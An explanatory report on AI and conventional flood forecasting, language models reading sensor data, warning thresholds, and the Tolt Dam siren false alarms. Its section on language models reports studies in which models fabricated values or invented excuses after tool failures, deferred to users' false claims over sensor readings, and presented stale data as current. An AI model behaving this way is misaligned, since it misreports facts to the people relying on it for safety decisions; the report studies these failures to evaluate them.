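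The labels come from news reports of floods, not water measurements. Suppose two towns each flood ten times, and the press reports eight floods in the first town and two in the second. A model trained on the reports would learn that the first town floods four times as often. If it correctly warned the second town of all ten floods, the evaluation would count eight of those warnings as false alarms. Google audited a random sample of 100 alerts per continent and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods, so the true precision is higher than published.

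The audit corrects the model's score, but the model was still trained on labels that favour places with more people and journalists. Its inputs include how built-up an area is, so it could have partly learned where floods make the news. The conference abstract acknowledges biases towards recent events, populated areas and places with more news coverage. The number of recorded floods also grows steeply with the amount of digitised news, and a careless analyst could mistake that increase for a change in the climate.

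Recall measured against GDACS is a better test because GDACS doesn't depend on the same news pipeline, but GDACS mainly contains large disasters. Google left out countries with fewer than ten GDACS events and says it can't estimate the model's accuracy well in many African countries. Its claim that the model does as well in South America and South East Asia as in rich countries is plausible, but nobody can yet extend that claim to the places with the least data.

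News reports also rarely give a usable water depth. A few centimetres in an underpass and two metres in a street may both be recorded as "flood", so a mayor can't tell from the forecasts which to expect. The forecasts cover only areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre.

### An hourly model that takes in new gauge data

Flash floods are hard for daily models to predict, even where gauges exist. A river that runs at 600 cubic metres per second for four hours and at 30 for the other 20 averages 125 for the day, which may not look dangerous. Tkacik (2026), in *The techniques AI uses to create images can help predict floods*, describes an hourly model from a team led by Penn State University that addresses this problem.

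One learned flood model uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. During training, the software adds random noise to records of rainfall and river flow, and the model learns to remove it. To make a forecast, the model fills in the coming hours so that they fit the data already known. Operators can add new gauge readings to that data at any time without retraining the model. The model can also produce several forecasts from the same data, and a wide spread between them indicates uncertainty and is a reason for caution.

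The team trained the model on data from 516 US river basins for 1990 to 2003 and tested it on 2009 to 2014. Chaopeng Shen, who led the work, said the model generally outperformed the best existing hourly models, including at high flows. It was less reliable in the centre of the country than near the coasts.

The model can also run in reverse and estimate the rainfall that most likely produced a recorded flow. Comparing that estimate with weather radar could help check the gauge. In normal use, however, the model fits its forecast to the readings it receives, including faulty ones, so new gauge data need checking before they go in.

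### The Texas Hill Country, 4 July 2025

Tkacik cites the central Texas floods of summer 2025 as an example of what an hourly model is for. The flooding began early on 4 July and killed more than 130 people, most of them along the Guadalupe river in Kerr County. The dead included 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp. NWS forecasters, not an AI system, issued the flood warnings.

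The NWS identified the flood danger and the region about half a day ahead, but did not predict the amount of rain or the valley at risk. At 1:18 p.m. on 3 July, it issued a flood watch that included Kerr County and mentioned isolated rainfall of 5 to 7 inches (about 125 to 180 millimetres). More than 10 inches then fell in places. Nim Kidd, head of the state's emergency management agency, complained that the forecasts had not predicted so much rain.

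Global weather models, including the AI ones, are poorly suited to a storm like this because many of them divide the world into squares about 25 kilometres wide. If 250 millimetres of rain falls on 100 square kilometres of one square and 40 millimetres falls on the rest, the average is about 74 millimetres, which is heavy but not obviously catastrophic. The main US high-resolution model, HRRR, is a conventional physical model with squares 3 kilometres wide. A model that fine can represent a storm over a single valley, but it can easily place the storm over the wrong valley.

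Google's flash-flood forecasts didn't exist yet, and they might not have helped, because Kerr County has about 18 people per square kilometre, below the 100 that Google requires.

Bob Fogarty of the National Weather Service said that the river gauge at Hunt recorded a rise of 22 feet (6.7 metres) in about two hours, then failed after reading 29.5 feet, when it was completely under water. The official peak is about 8 feet higher. A forecast model that kept using the last reading would have underestimated the flood from then on. The gauge was also downstream of Camp Mystic, so it couldn't have given the camp any lead time.

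The NWS issued a flash-flood warning at 1:14 a.m., which set off alerts on mobile phones, and a flash-flood emergency, its highest level, at 4:03 a.m. It preliminarily estimates that the first warnings came more than three hours before flash flooding began, which is a long lead time for a flash flood.

Many people still didn't get the message. It was the night before a public holiday, most people were asleep, and phone coverage along the river was patchy. Kerr County had no flood sirens, although officials had discussed them for years and failed to get a grant. At 4:22 a firefighter asked a county dispatcher to send residents a message through CodeRED, a local phone alert system. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received a CodeRED message about an hour later, and others only after 10 o'clock.

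Receiving the warning wasn't always enough either. A spokesman for the family that runs Camp Mystic said its director had received the 1:14 alert, but staff didn't immediately begin moving the girls out of their cabins. The alert covered a large area, and he could not tell from it how high the water would rise at the cabins.

The forecast failure therefore mattered most on the afternoon of 3 July, when a forecast of 10 inches of rain over the upper Guadalupe might have persuaded camps to move people in daylight. After 1:14, the larger failures were in delivering the warning and acting on it, and warnings from a better river model would have depended on the same phones and dispatchers.

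## How well language models interpret sensor readings

A learned river model receives numbers in fixed positions, so its developers know which one is the rainfall, whereas a language model receives text that a person or program has to prepare. What that text includes and how it is written can affect the answer more than the size of the model does.

### How readings reach the model

The simplest way for a sensor reading to reach a language model is in a typed question. If a resident writes "the gauge reads 2.4, is that bad?", the model lacks the unit, location, time of measurement and flood threshold. It can ask for these details or answer as if the river were typical.

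An engineer might instead paste in a table, which supplies more readings but often little more context, because only the people who run the station know what a heading such as "H1" means. Tables also get long, since a gauge that reports every five minutes produces 2,016 readings a week.

A language model with tools can request readings from a database and write code to analyse them. The code does the arithmetic reliably, but the model can put the wrong numbers into it. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes a model that had to list factory machines with readings outside the normal range. It fetched the right data, then wrote a wrong value into its Python code, so its list included a machine whose reading was normal.

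A model receives a chart as an image and has to estimate values from the axis. If a chart 400 pixels high covers 0 to 8 metres, each pixel is 2 centimetres. An error of five pixels is then 10 centimetres, which can make the model misjudge whether the river is above a threshold. Plotting software may also draw a straight line across a gap in the readings, which hides that the gauge had stopped.

### Tokens, summaries and missing context

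Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. A common word is often a single token, but a number can become several. Depending on the model, a stage reading of 12.07 might become "12", "." and "07", and the model has to infer from these pieces that 12.07 is slightly more than 11.98. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research which found that this splitting makes models lose information about how numbers compare in size.

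Developers often summarise sensor readings before giving them to a language model. Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026), in *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, summarised recordings from an engine test bench. They first gave their models one row of readings at a time, but the results were unstable. They then cut the recordings into windows of about ten seconds and calculated each signal's average, minimum, maximum, range and largest jump, and how closely certain pairs of signals moved together.

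Summarising sensor readings by their average, minimum, maximum, range and largest jump makes a flat record obvious, because the range is zero, but it can hide the direction of change. If a river rises from 1 metre to 3 in one window and falls back through the same levels in another, all five numbers are identical for both windows. A model that receives only those numbers can't tell a growing flood from one that is draining away, so the summary also needs to include the trend.

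Even a good summary of sensor readings leaves out what is normal for the site. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) describes a prompt for a simulated chemical plant that is meant to supply some of this context. The prompt explains what each measurement is, lists the possible faults and tells the model not to invent numbers. A similar prompt for a river gauge would need the datum, the time of the last reading, any quality flags, the flood threshold and recent rainfall upstream.

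A prompt can also rule out the right answer. The chemical plant's list of possible faults includes a sticking valve and a lost feed but no failed sensor, and the prompt presents the list as complete. A model that follows these instructions will attribute a failed sensor's readings to a fault in the plant itself.

### Several readings just below their limits

Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five language models on 60 invented indoor scenarios involving gases, dust, heat, noise and vibration. Each model received every scenario three times as a table and three times as prose, for a total of 1,800 calls. The prompts gave the limit for each sensor. Iqbal set the models to give their most likely answer, so the repeats probably add little evidence.

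In 20 scenarios, a single sensor was over its limit, sometimes by only 1%. The models scored between 0.975 and 1.000 on comparing readings with limits. That is reassuring, because language models have a reputation for mistakes such as judging 9.11 larger than 9.9.

In another 20 scenarios, several sensor readings were raised but none was over its limit. Iqbal expected the models to advise some precaution, such as ventilating the room, and reports that they almost never did. The table compares scores (out of 1) for these scenarios with scores for those in which one reading was over its limit.

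| Model | Hazard classification: several raised | Hazard classification: one over limit | Recommended actions: several raised | Recommended actions: one over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.008 | 0.242 | 0.000 | 0.283 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.769 |
| DeepSeek | 0.208 | 0.217 | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Kimi | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.131 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.076 |

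Iqbal's standard for the gas and dust scenarios is an additive index from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

Here each C is a measured concentration and each L is its limit. A total above 1 is a cause for concern even if every reading is below its own limit. One scenario has 56 parts per million (ppm) of carbon monoxide, 1,640 ppm of carbon dioxide, 44 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre and 810 parts per billion of organic vapours:

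56/70 + 1640/2000 + 44/55 + 810/1000 = 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23

The 3.23 isn't a good measure of the danger, because the index is only for substances with similar effects on the body, as Iqbal acknowledges. Carbon monoxide stops blood from carrying oxygen, while fine particles mainly harm the lungs and heart, so adding them has little meaning. With four sensors, the index also passes 1 whenever each reading is just over a quarter of its limit. Opening a window would still be sensible advice, because four readings at about 80% of their limits suggest a badly ventilated room.

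The carbon monoxide limit also needs checking. Iqbal says 70 ppm is the concentration that NIOSH, the US agency for workplace health research, lists as immediately dangerous to life or health. That seems low for an immediate threat, and long exposure has separate limits. If the appropriate limit for a full day indoors were 50 ppm, the carbon monoxide in this example would exceed it by itself, and the scenario would no longer be about combined readings.

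The scoring causes more serious problems. Gemini recognised every reading over its limit and usually recommended suitable actions, but scored only 0.017 for classifying those hazards. Iqbal explains that the scorer withheld credit when a model gave its verdict and its reasons in separate sentences, and calls the hazard scores lower bounds. DeepSeek's hazard score was almost the same in both kinds of scenario, so it is no evidence of a special weakness with combined readings.

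When several sensors' readings were raised, the models scored between 0 and 0.292 on comparing readings with limits, although Iqbal says they correctly described each sensor as within its safe range. Gemini's score was originally 1.000, but it fell to 0.000 when Iqbal corrected the scorer to account for Gemini repeating the question. Iqbal checked 30 answers by hand and found that they matched the corrected scores, but this doesn't explain why correct comparisons would score 0.

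The scores for recommended actions are the most informative. GPT-4o and Gemini did much worse when several sensors had raised readings than when one was over its limit, which supports Iqbal's conclusion. Kimi and Llama did badly in both cases. DeepSeek recommended more than half of the expected actions even with every reading below its limit, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all five models consistently gave no precautionary warning.

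AI flood advisers face a similar problem, because a river at 80% of its warning level, saturated soil and a forecast of heavy rain may each be below its own warning threshold. These conditions combine physically, unlike carbon monoxide and dust, because saturated soil absorbs little of the rain. Iqbal tested models that are now well behind the best available, and only on indoor hazards with readings free of noise and drift. The results are a good reason to test an adviser on combined readings before using it, but they don't predict how a current model would do.

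### When a user contradicts a sensor

Zhang and colleagues tested what a language model does when sensor readings contradict a user. In a typical case, readings from a motion sensor show that someone is walking, but the user claims to be sitting at a desk. The model must choose one of four answers. The researchers call it "authority inversion" when the model accepts the user's claim even though the sensor should have priority.

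The paper tested four models with between 4 and 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The 576 conflicts reported in its abstract are 144 activity-recognition conflicts, each counted once per model. The full benchmark has 252 distinct conflicts across activity recognition, smart homes and health.

On activity recognition, the models almost always followed the user rather than the sensor. The paper's text gives the range as 88.8% to 100%, but the lowest figure in its results is 90.0%. The 88.8% seems to be the difference between how often one model followed the user and how often it followed the sensor. No model followed the sensor more than 1.6% of the time, and the largest model did no better than the smallest.

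The format of the readings made a large difference. For activity recognition, the models received 14 numbers with labels such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801", which most people would also find hard to interpret. Smart-home readings came as event logs with room names, and the largest model followed the sensor in 37.5% of conflicts. Health readings came with plain labels and the person's usual values, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a baseline of 65. No model followed the user more than 15% of the time on the health readings.

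These tasks differ in more than format, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. A fairer test used the same readings translated into descriptions. On the motion readings, this raised one model's accuracy from under 2% to about 15%, but another's only from 0% to about 5% or 6%. When the models rejected the user's claim, they didn't always follow the sensor. On the health questions, two of the four mostly chose an answer that neither the sensor nor the user supported.

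#### Why the readings had so little effect

A language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, and adding text to the prompt changes it. With only four possible answers, very few directions of change can affect which answer the model chooses. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the change lay in those directions, ignoring changes in the overall size of the state:

context integration ratio = size of the change that can affect the answer / size of the whole change

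For a model with 4,096 numbers in its state, a random change would have a ratio of about √(4/4095), or 0.031. On activity recognition, the sensor readings had a ratio of 0.027 in Llama, so they affected its answer about as little as a random change might. In the other three models, the ratio was between 0.056 and 0.080, low but above the random level. The user's claim had a higher ratio than the sensor readings in every model.

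Llama followed the user about 90% of the time even though it hadn't gone through the training that makes chat models helpful and agreeable, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. The simplest explanation is that the models couldn't interpret the motion readings and used the only evidence they could interpret.

#### What the correction achieved

The researchers also developed a correction that weakens the influence of the user's claim. It raised accuracy on activity recognition from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%, which is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers.

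How the method works probably explains this result. At certain layers, it blends the model's internal state with the state produced by the question and answer options without any readings or claims. This suppresses the user's claim but may also suppress the readings. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models sensor readings without a contradictory user claim, accuracy was between 28.6% and 40.5%. The correction lowered it to between 23.0% and 29.0%.

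In another experiment, researchers pushed the model's internal state towards the correct answer and away from the user's. This reversed 80.2% of the wrong answers, whereas random pushes reversed none. The result confirms that the directions they identified control the answer, but an operator couldn't use this method to correct the model because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

The sensor was right in every conflict because the researchers designed the test that way. The study therefore shows that the models failed to use good data, not that they misjudged which source was more reliable. Making a flood adviser always trust the sensor would be a poor fix. On the afternoon of the Valencia flood, the gauge readings were falling when police reported that the Poyo ravine had overflowed, and the police report was the better guide to the danger.

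### Diagnosing faults from readings

Studies from industry test language models on harder tasks than comparing a reading with a limit. In *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano could find faults in a simulated air-conditioning system from hourly readings. The prompts contained raw readings, summary statistics, or both.

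Summary statistics seemed to work better than raw readings alone. With the statistics, GPT-4.1-nano caught 99% of the faulty periods, and 73% of the periods it flagged were faulty. With only raw readings, it caught between 84% and 93%, at about the same precision.

The scores imply that about 73% of the periods were faulty. A program that flagged every period would therefore catch all the faults with 73% precision. A simple statistical rule got the same score, slightly outperforming all the language models. The summaries may have helped the model mainly by making it flag more periods, and this test can't show whether they helped it recognise faults.

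A language model can give a wrong explanation that sounds convincing. In one case, a model flagged an airflow of 1,000 as well above the previous maximum, which it also gave as 1,000, and suggested a sensor malfunction or an operational fault. There was no fault, and an engineer would have recognised the high airflow as normal during heavy cooling.

Lee and colleagues also gave the models their own earlier predictions along with the correct answers. Most models got worse and kept reporting faults through a long period that had none. GPT-4o with raw readings recovered during that period, then missed the next fault. The researchers left for future work the question of whether a language model can distinguish a system fault from a drifting sensor.

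The engine study by Abboush and colleagues addresses that question more directly, because its faults included noise and constant offsets that the researchers added to signals. They trained four small language models on examples and tested them on 38 recordings. The best two, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, each identified the right fault in 31. With so few recordings, their true accuracy could plausibly be from about 67% to 91%. A third model got 29 right, and the fourth got 4 right.

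The models often confused noise in the accelerator-pedal signal with an offset in the same signal, because the two produced similar summaries. Every test recording came from a run that had failed a safety check, so the study doesn't show how often the models would report a fault in a healthy engine.

#### Knowledge about sensors

A model also needs to know which readings matter. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions about ten types of industrial machine, but the questions included no readings. A typical question asks which sensor would best reveal a fault in the rotor windings of an electric motor.

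OpenAI's o1 did best, answering 60.4% of the questions correctly. Three human experts averaged 60.2% on a smaller sample. When the researchers reworded the questions and reordered the answers, o1's score fell to 44.2%, although the facts it needed hadn't changed. Letting models search Wikipedia and research papers didn't reliably improve their accuracy, and one Llama model's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 48.4%.

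Training a model on the subject raises its score, but it can still get most altered questions wrong. In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, Damarla and Zhu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on part of a question set. Its accuracy on new questions from the set rose from 55.4% to 88.0%, but was only 41% to 43% on altered versions of them. The questions come from templates and a limited set of tables, so the model probably learned their patterns along with some engineering. A search program that only matched each answer with similar training questions reached 73.4%, well above the model's score before training.

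#### Newer models and a faulty coffee machine

*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) included more recent models, among them Claude 5 Sonnet, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers simulated an espresso machine with nine possible faults, such as limescale or a broken heating element. The models received readings from eight sensors and guessed the fault. If they were wrong, they could run a test and take another reading.

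The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best first-guess accuracy, at 61.1%, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Claude 5 Sonnet needed an average of 2.26 attempts, more than the 1.74 of its predecessor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so a newer model isn't always better at this. The sensors always worked, and McCabe and colleagues used short snapshots of their readings to avoid known weaknesses in how language models handle long series.

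They also found that when a model's first guess varied between repeated runs of the same problem, it needed about twice as many attempts to find the fault and did roughly as well as guessing by elimination. An operator could ask a model the same question several times and distrust it if the answers differ. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the model is right, because it can make the same mistake every time.

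### Stale, wrong and contradictory readings

The studies above mostly gave the models accurate data. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) deliberately corrupted what software tools returned to a language model. They tested five set-ups on 120 general tasks, ten for each of 12 kinds of fault. The set-ups used GPT-4.1 mini and models from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families.

The models handled obvious failures well. On average, they responded properly to 9.4 out of ten error messages and 8.6 out of ten timeouts, but to only 5.0 out of ten stale results, 5.2 contradictory ones and 4.2 empty ones. In one task, a user asked for India's latest population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five set-ups presented that figure as current.

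A language model that treats a five-hour-old river level as current is making a mistake. A search for high readings finds nothing when the river is low, but also when the station is offline, so the model has to treat an empty result as missing information rather than evidence of a low river.

Retrying the request fixed the timeouts for the weakest model but barely helped with stale data, and the model still passed only three or four of every ten stale-data tasks. This is unsurprising because a jammed gauge would return the same number on every request. Mazumder and Lia wrote the tasks with stale and contradictory data themselves and regard the result as a hypothesis. None of the tasks involved flood or structural sensors.

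Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested language models on 1,024 tasks in which a tool never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated an unsupported value or invented an excuse for not answering. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but up to 45.3% were when it reported "ok" and returned a stale, corrupted or otherwise unusable value.

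*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) summarises experiments in which language models often accepted answers from a deliberately faulty calculator that gave no error message. The models were better at detecting the faulty answers when the prompt included a short warning.

These results suggest a simple precaution. If a software check finds that a gauge has failed, the program should send the model an explicit error instead of the last value. The check probably shouldn't depend on a language model. *OperAItor* (2026) reports 13 plant stops in a simulated chemical plant controlled by a small language model when nothing checked the model's actions, 7 when fixed rules checked them and 15 when a language model did.

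A brief search found no tests of current frontier models with code tools on faulty, stale or contradictory sensor readings. These models may well do better than the ones in these studies, because code can compare timestamps, count repeated values and calculate trends without the model having to process the numbers as tokens. But these checks help only if the model runs them, and code cannot recover a datum or maintenance record that nobody supplied.

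A useful test would use real records from rivers and structures, with known faults added to some of them. It would also need many correct readings, including some from real floods, because otherwise a model that labeled every reading faulty would get a perfect score. Some prompts should contain false claims from users. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) already does this for computer networks, using trouble reports that name the wrong device or cause, and measures whether agents such as Claude Code correct the mistake or repeat it.

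## When a reading justifies a warning

Even a model that interprets every reading correctly can rarely predict a flood with certainty, so someone has to decide how likely a flood must be to justify a warning. Most warning systems set this threshold in advance.

### What moving a threshold does

In an invented example, a town has records of 1,000 storms, 100 of which caused floods. Three hours into a storm, the upstream gauge reads 3 metres on average if a flood follows and 2 metres if none does, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in both cases. The two sets of readings overlap, so no threshold completely separates storms that cause floods from storms that don't.

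| Threshold (metres) | Floods with a warning | Missed floods | False alarms | Warnings followed by a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 98 | 2 | 450 | 18% |
| 2.5 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 37% |
| 3.0 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 71% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 metres removes 430 false alarms but adds 48 missed floods. Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error. If a second gauge or a rainfall forecast halved the standard deviation, a threshold of 2.5 metres would miss 2 floods and cause 20 false alarms.

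The table can't show which threshold is best, because that depends on how much worse a missed flood is than a false alarm.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose acting on a warning costs C, whether or not the flood comes, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the probability of a flood is p, then on average:

cost of warning = C

cost of not warning = p × L

Warning is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which means when

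p > C/L

The cost-loss rule justifies a warning when the probability of the event is at least C/L, where C is the cost of acting on the warning and L is the loss that acting would prevent. If L is 50 times C, a probability of 2% is enough. At exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 warnings would be false alarms, and the town would still break even.

In the example above, the probability of a flood reaches 2% at a reading of about 2.1 metres, so that is the best threshold when L is 50C. If L were only 3C, the probability would have to exceed 33%, and the best threshold would be about 2.9 metres. The threshold for clearing a campsite can therefore be lower than the threshold for closing a factory, even when both warnings rely on the same gauge.

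Under this rule, a disagreement about the evidence matters only if it could change the decision to warn. In the earlier example of a two-metre jump with rain on the radar, the probability of a flood was 77% or 25%, depending on the assumptions. Both figures are far above 2%, so officials who expect to prevent a loss of 50C should warn either way. If the radar shows no rain and the probability is about 1%, they shouldn't warn on that evidence alone. Below a large dam, where L might be 200C, a 1% probability would justify a warning because the threshold would be 0.5%.

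### Why waiting for certainty can cost more

A late warning prevents less loss because people have less time to move. Suppose that at noon the probability of a flood is 4%, and that a warning would cost C and prevent a loss of 50C if the flood came. Warning at noon would prevent a loss of 2C on average, for a net gain of C.

If officials wait until evening, they will know whether the flood is coming, but a warning will prevent only 10C. They will need to warn in 4% of cases, for an average gain of 4% of 9C, or 0.36C. Waiting eliminates false alarms but still leaves the town worse off. Waiting would be better only if the evening warning could prevent more than 26C.

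This supports early precaution on weak evidence, but only if the probability is about right. If a model gives a 2% chance of flooding before storms that cause floods only 0.5% of the time, and L is 50C, the warnings cost four times as much as the losses they prevent. Errors like this are hard to detect because an operator with 100 correct forecasts of 2% should expect two floods but has a 13% chance of seeing none.

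The rule also treats the town as a single decision-maker. In practice, a shopkeeper may lose a day's trade to protect someone else's house, and the official who issues the warning may lose her job over a false alarm. Putting a price on deaths is also difficult, but officials who refuse to do so must still decide whether to issue a warning.

### When false alarms change what people do

The simple rule assumes that a false alarm today has no effect on the next warning. If it makes people less likely to respond, it has an extra cost, D, which applies only when the flood doesn't come. The average cost of warning is then C + (1 − p) × D, and the rule becomes

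p > (C + D)/(L + D)

Suppose one false alarm lowers the response to the next real flood by 2 percentage points, and a full response to that flood would prevent a loss of 50C. D is then 2% of 50C, or C, and the required probability rises from 2% to about 3.9%. If the response falls by 10 points, D is 5C and the required probability is about 11%.

The case for early precaution therefore depends partly on the size of D. Repeated false alarms at a dam in the US state of Washington have become an unplanned test of their effects, though AI was not involved.

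### Tolt Dam's sirens

The South Fork Tolt Dam belongs to the City of Seattle and supplies 30% of the metropolitan area's water. Carnation, a town of 2,158 people, is about 23 kilometres downstream. If the dam failed, the flood would take at least an hour and a half to reach Carnation. The City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025) describes what happened to the sirens meant to warn the town.

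At about 11:15 on 28 July 2020, the sirens signalled residents to evacuate, although the dam was fine. Seattle's control centre received no notice that the sirens were sounding, and its controls couldn't stop them. Carnation's staff tried to reach Seattle, got no answer and began telling colleagues that the warning was real.

Cars blocked the few roads out of town, and some drivers cut through gardens or left their vehicles and ran. A 911 dispatcher determined at 11:24 that it was a false alarm, and by 11:30 police and firefighters were telling people so while the sirens continued. The sirens sounded for 38 minutes in all. The likely cause was a short circuit. Someone had drilled a hole in a panel during maintenance, and metal shavings had probably fallen into a backup controller.

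Seattle sped up a project to replace the sirens, but the work caused more problems. The reviewers list more than 15 incidents between July 2020 and March 2024, including false alarms, missed tests and mistaken reports. In June 2023, residents probably heard a siren at a Girl Scout camp. Seattle's operators sent their own system a stop command as a precaution. The old sirens apparently broadcast it as strange tones because of a programming error. Two months later, a technician pressed the wrong button and set off a siren for about four seconds.

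A time zone difference caused the false alarm in Carnation on 27 March 2024. An employee of the siren contractor was working remotely from Illinois and didn't know that his computer was connected to the live system. The software scheduled its weekly noon test using the time on his computer, which was two hours ahead of Carnation, so at least one siren sounded at 10:00. Many residents couldn't make out the words identifying it as a test, and some began to evacuate.

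Two days later the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the dam's safety, wrote to Seattle. It said the frequent tests and false alarms had made the system "detrimental instead of beneficial to public safety", and asked the city to look for alternatives. Seattle then disconnected the sirens and commissioned the review.

The reviewers recommended leaving the sirens disconnected while Carnation improved its emergency planning. Local authorities could then remove the sirens or take over a simpler version. The Texas flood of July 2025 came days after the reviewers finished. They left all their findings unchanged in the City of Seattle's *Response of the Tolt Dam Early Warning System independent panel* (2025), noting that the Texas disaster was a river flood, not a dam failure.

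In Carnation, by contrast, Seattle reconnected the sirens at the town's request and planned a full test for 1 November 2025, according to City of Carnation's *Be Dam Ready*. Valley Record's *Old Tolt Dam Early Warning System taken out of Carnation* (2026) reports that the sirens have been back in service since that month. Seattle now tests them aloud once a year instead of every week, according to Seattle Public Utilities' *Tolt Dam Early Warning System*.

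### One real warning in 20,000

Engineers estimated in 2023 that the dam has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in any year. KUOW's *Multiple false alarms warning of a dam failure* reports that residents heard eight false alarms in four years, or about twice a year. At those rates, there would be about 20,000 false alarms and one real failure in 10,000 years. If the alarm always sounded in a real failure, roughly one alarm in 20,000 would be genuine.

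Both inputs are rough, because nobody can check a 1-in-10,000 estimate against experience and the false alarms came while contractors were installing and testing a new system. If the dam were ten times as likely to fail, the figure would be 1 in 2,000.

A four-second blast is also much weaker evidence of a failure than an evacuation message that lasts many minutes. If only the July 2020 alarm counts as a long evacuation message, the rate of false alarms of this type is one in four years, and about one such message in 2,500 would be real.

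Leaving isn't foolish even if the chance that the warning is real is only one in 20,000. Suppose a resident who ignored a real warning would die, and that avoiding a death is worth $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use. Avoiding a 1-in-20,000 chance of death is then worth $500, and many people would walk up a hill for less than that. But a resident who hears the sirens and has an hour and a half can first check for a phone alert or turn on the radio, which takes little effort and removes most of the doubt.

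The City of Seattle reviewers similarly proposed that, if the town kept the sirens, it use them to tell people to look for more information rather than to evacuate immediately.

### How much the sirens add

For a siren, L is only the loss it prevents beyond what phones, radio and police would prevent. The City of Seattle reviewers had no simulation for Tolt, so they used one that estimated the percentage of people warned over time at another dam with almost identical warning methods.

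| Minutes after the first warning | Day, with sirens | Day, without | Night, with sirens | Night, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56 | 16 | 30 | 5 |
| 30 | 92 | 65 | 70 | 23 |
| 60 | 99+ | 99 | 93 | 75 |
| 90 | 99+ | 99+ | 99+ | 96 |

The reviewers concluded that other methods would probably give enough warning without the sirens, which is convincing for a daytime failure but less so for one at night. They estimate that without sirens, it would take 13 minutes to detect a failure and start notifying the public. Someone who hears the warning an hour after that would have about 17 minutes before the flood could reach the town. By then, the sirens would have reached another 18% of the population, which in Carnation is nearly 400 people. Residents further upstream would have less time, and some have poor phone coverage.

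The reviewers point out that the flood's estimated travel time is a worst case, and that staff would very likely notice a problem before the dam failed.

### The sensors worked and the sirens didn't

Several instruments monitor the dam for signs of failure. One measures the reservoir level, three electrical cable loops in the top of the dam would break if the embankment moved apart, and two gauges measure the river downstream. If a reading crosses its threshold, an alarm sounds in Seattle's control centre and operators check the dam by camera. According to the City of Seattle review, the new system could also set off the sirens automatically if readings met preset conditions and no operator checked the dam and intervened within 20 minutes.

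The reviewers found that this detection equipment had performed well and recommended keeping it. The problems were mainly in the sirens and the testing procedures. Seattle owns the dam and commissioned the review, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the incident list supports the finding.

In December 1994 the instruments gave faulty readings that started an emergency response inside the city government. The false alarm reached only staff who could check it, and the sirens did not sound.

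Raising the thresholds on the dam's instruments would therefore not have prevented any of the false alarms since 2020 whose cause is known, and it would have made the system slower to detect a real failure. An operator who wants fewer false alarms needs to know whether they come from cautious thresholds or broken equipment, because the remedies are different.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

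A City of Seattle review summarises research suggesting that a single false alarm does little harm. In 2000 a siren system below Casitas Dam in California malfunctioned during a test and broadcast instructions to flee to higher ground. Hundreds of people reportedly ran for their cars. A study of the event concluded that false alarms can frustrate people but don't make them less willing to respond, and may help them learn what to do.

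Warnings about a real danger that then passes also seem to do little damage to credibility. In February 2017, erosion threatened a spillway at Oroville Dam in California and nearly 180,000 people evacuated, but the spillway held. The reviewers say that research on similar events has found no loss of credibility.

Repeated soundings do more harm than a single one. The reviewers report that frequent tests, unplanned soundings and multiple false alarms have made warning systems less credible, and that people tend to ignore a siren that often sounds by mistake. In Carnation, residents, officials and some of Seattle's own staff said they had lost confidence in the sirens. One resident wrote that many people "have been conditioned to not take this alarm seriously".

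What people say about a siren may not predict what they do when it sounds. After nearly four years of incidents, some residents still began to leave in March 2024, and the local senior centre used its vans to evacuate people. Nobody seems to have counted how many stayed, so it's unclear how far compliance had fallen. The reviewers also give no figures for the effect of each additional false alarm, which an operator would need to calculate D.

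This evidence suggests that D is small for an occasional precautionary warning, particularly if officials can point to a real danger afterwards, and larger for another malfunction in a long series. For most flood warnings, fear of crying wolf is probably a weak reason to wait. But a utility with faulty sirens has good reason to repair them before the next emergency, because the malfunctions may make people less likely to respond to its justified warnings.

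In another case, at the end of November 2026, officials in Washington State set off tsunami sirens along the coast too early after an earthquake near Alaska, and they are reviewing their procedures (Chitnis, 2026, *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake*). People evacuated, and the state's emergency management agency took the blame (Whatcom News, 2026, *WA Emergency Management Takes Blame for False Tsunami Sirens*). The earthquake was real, which may limit the damage to public trust, but it is too soon to tell.

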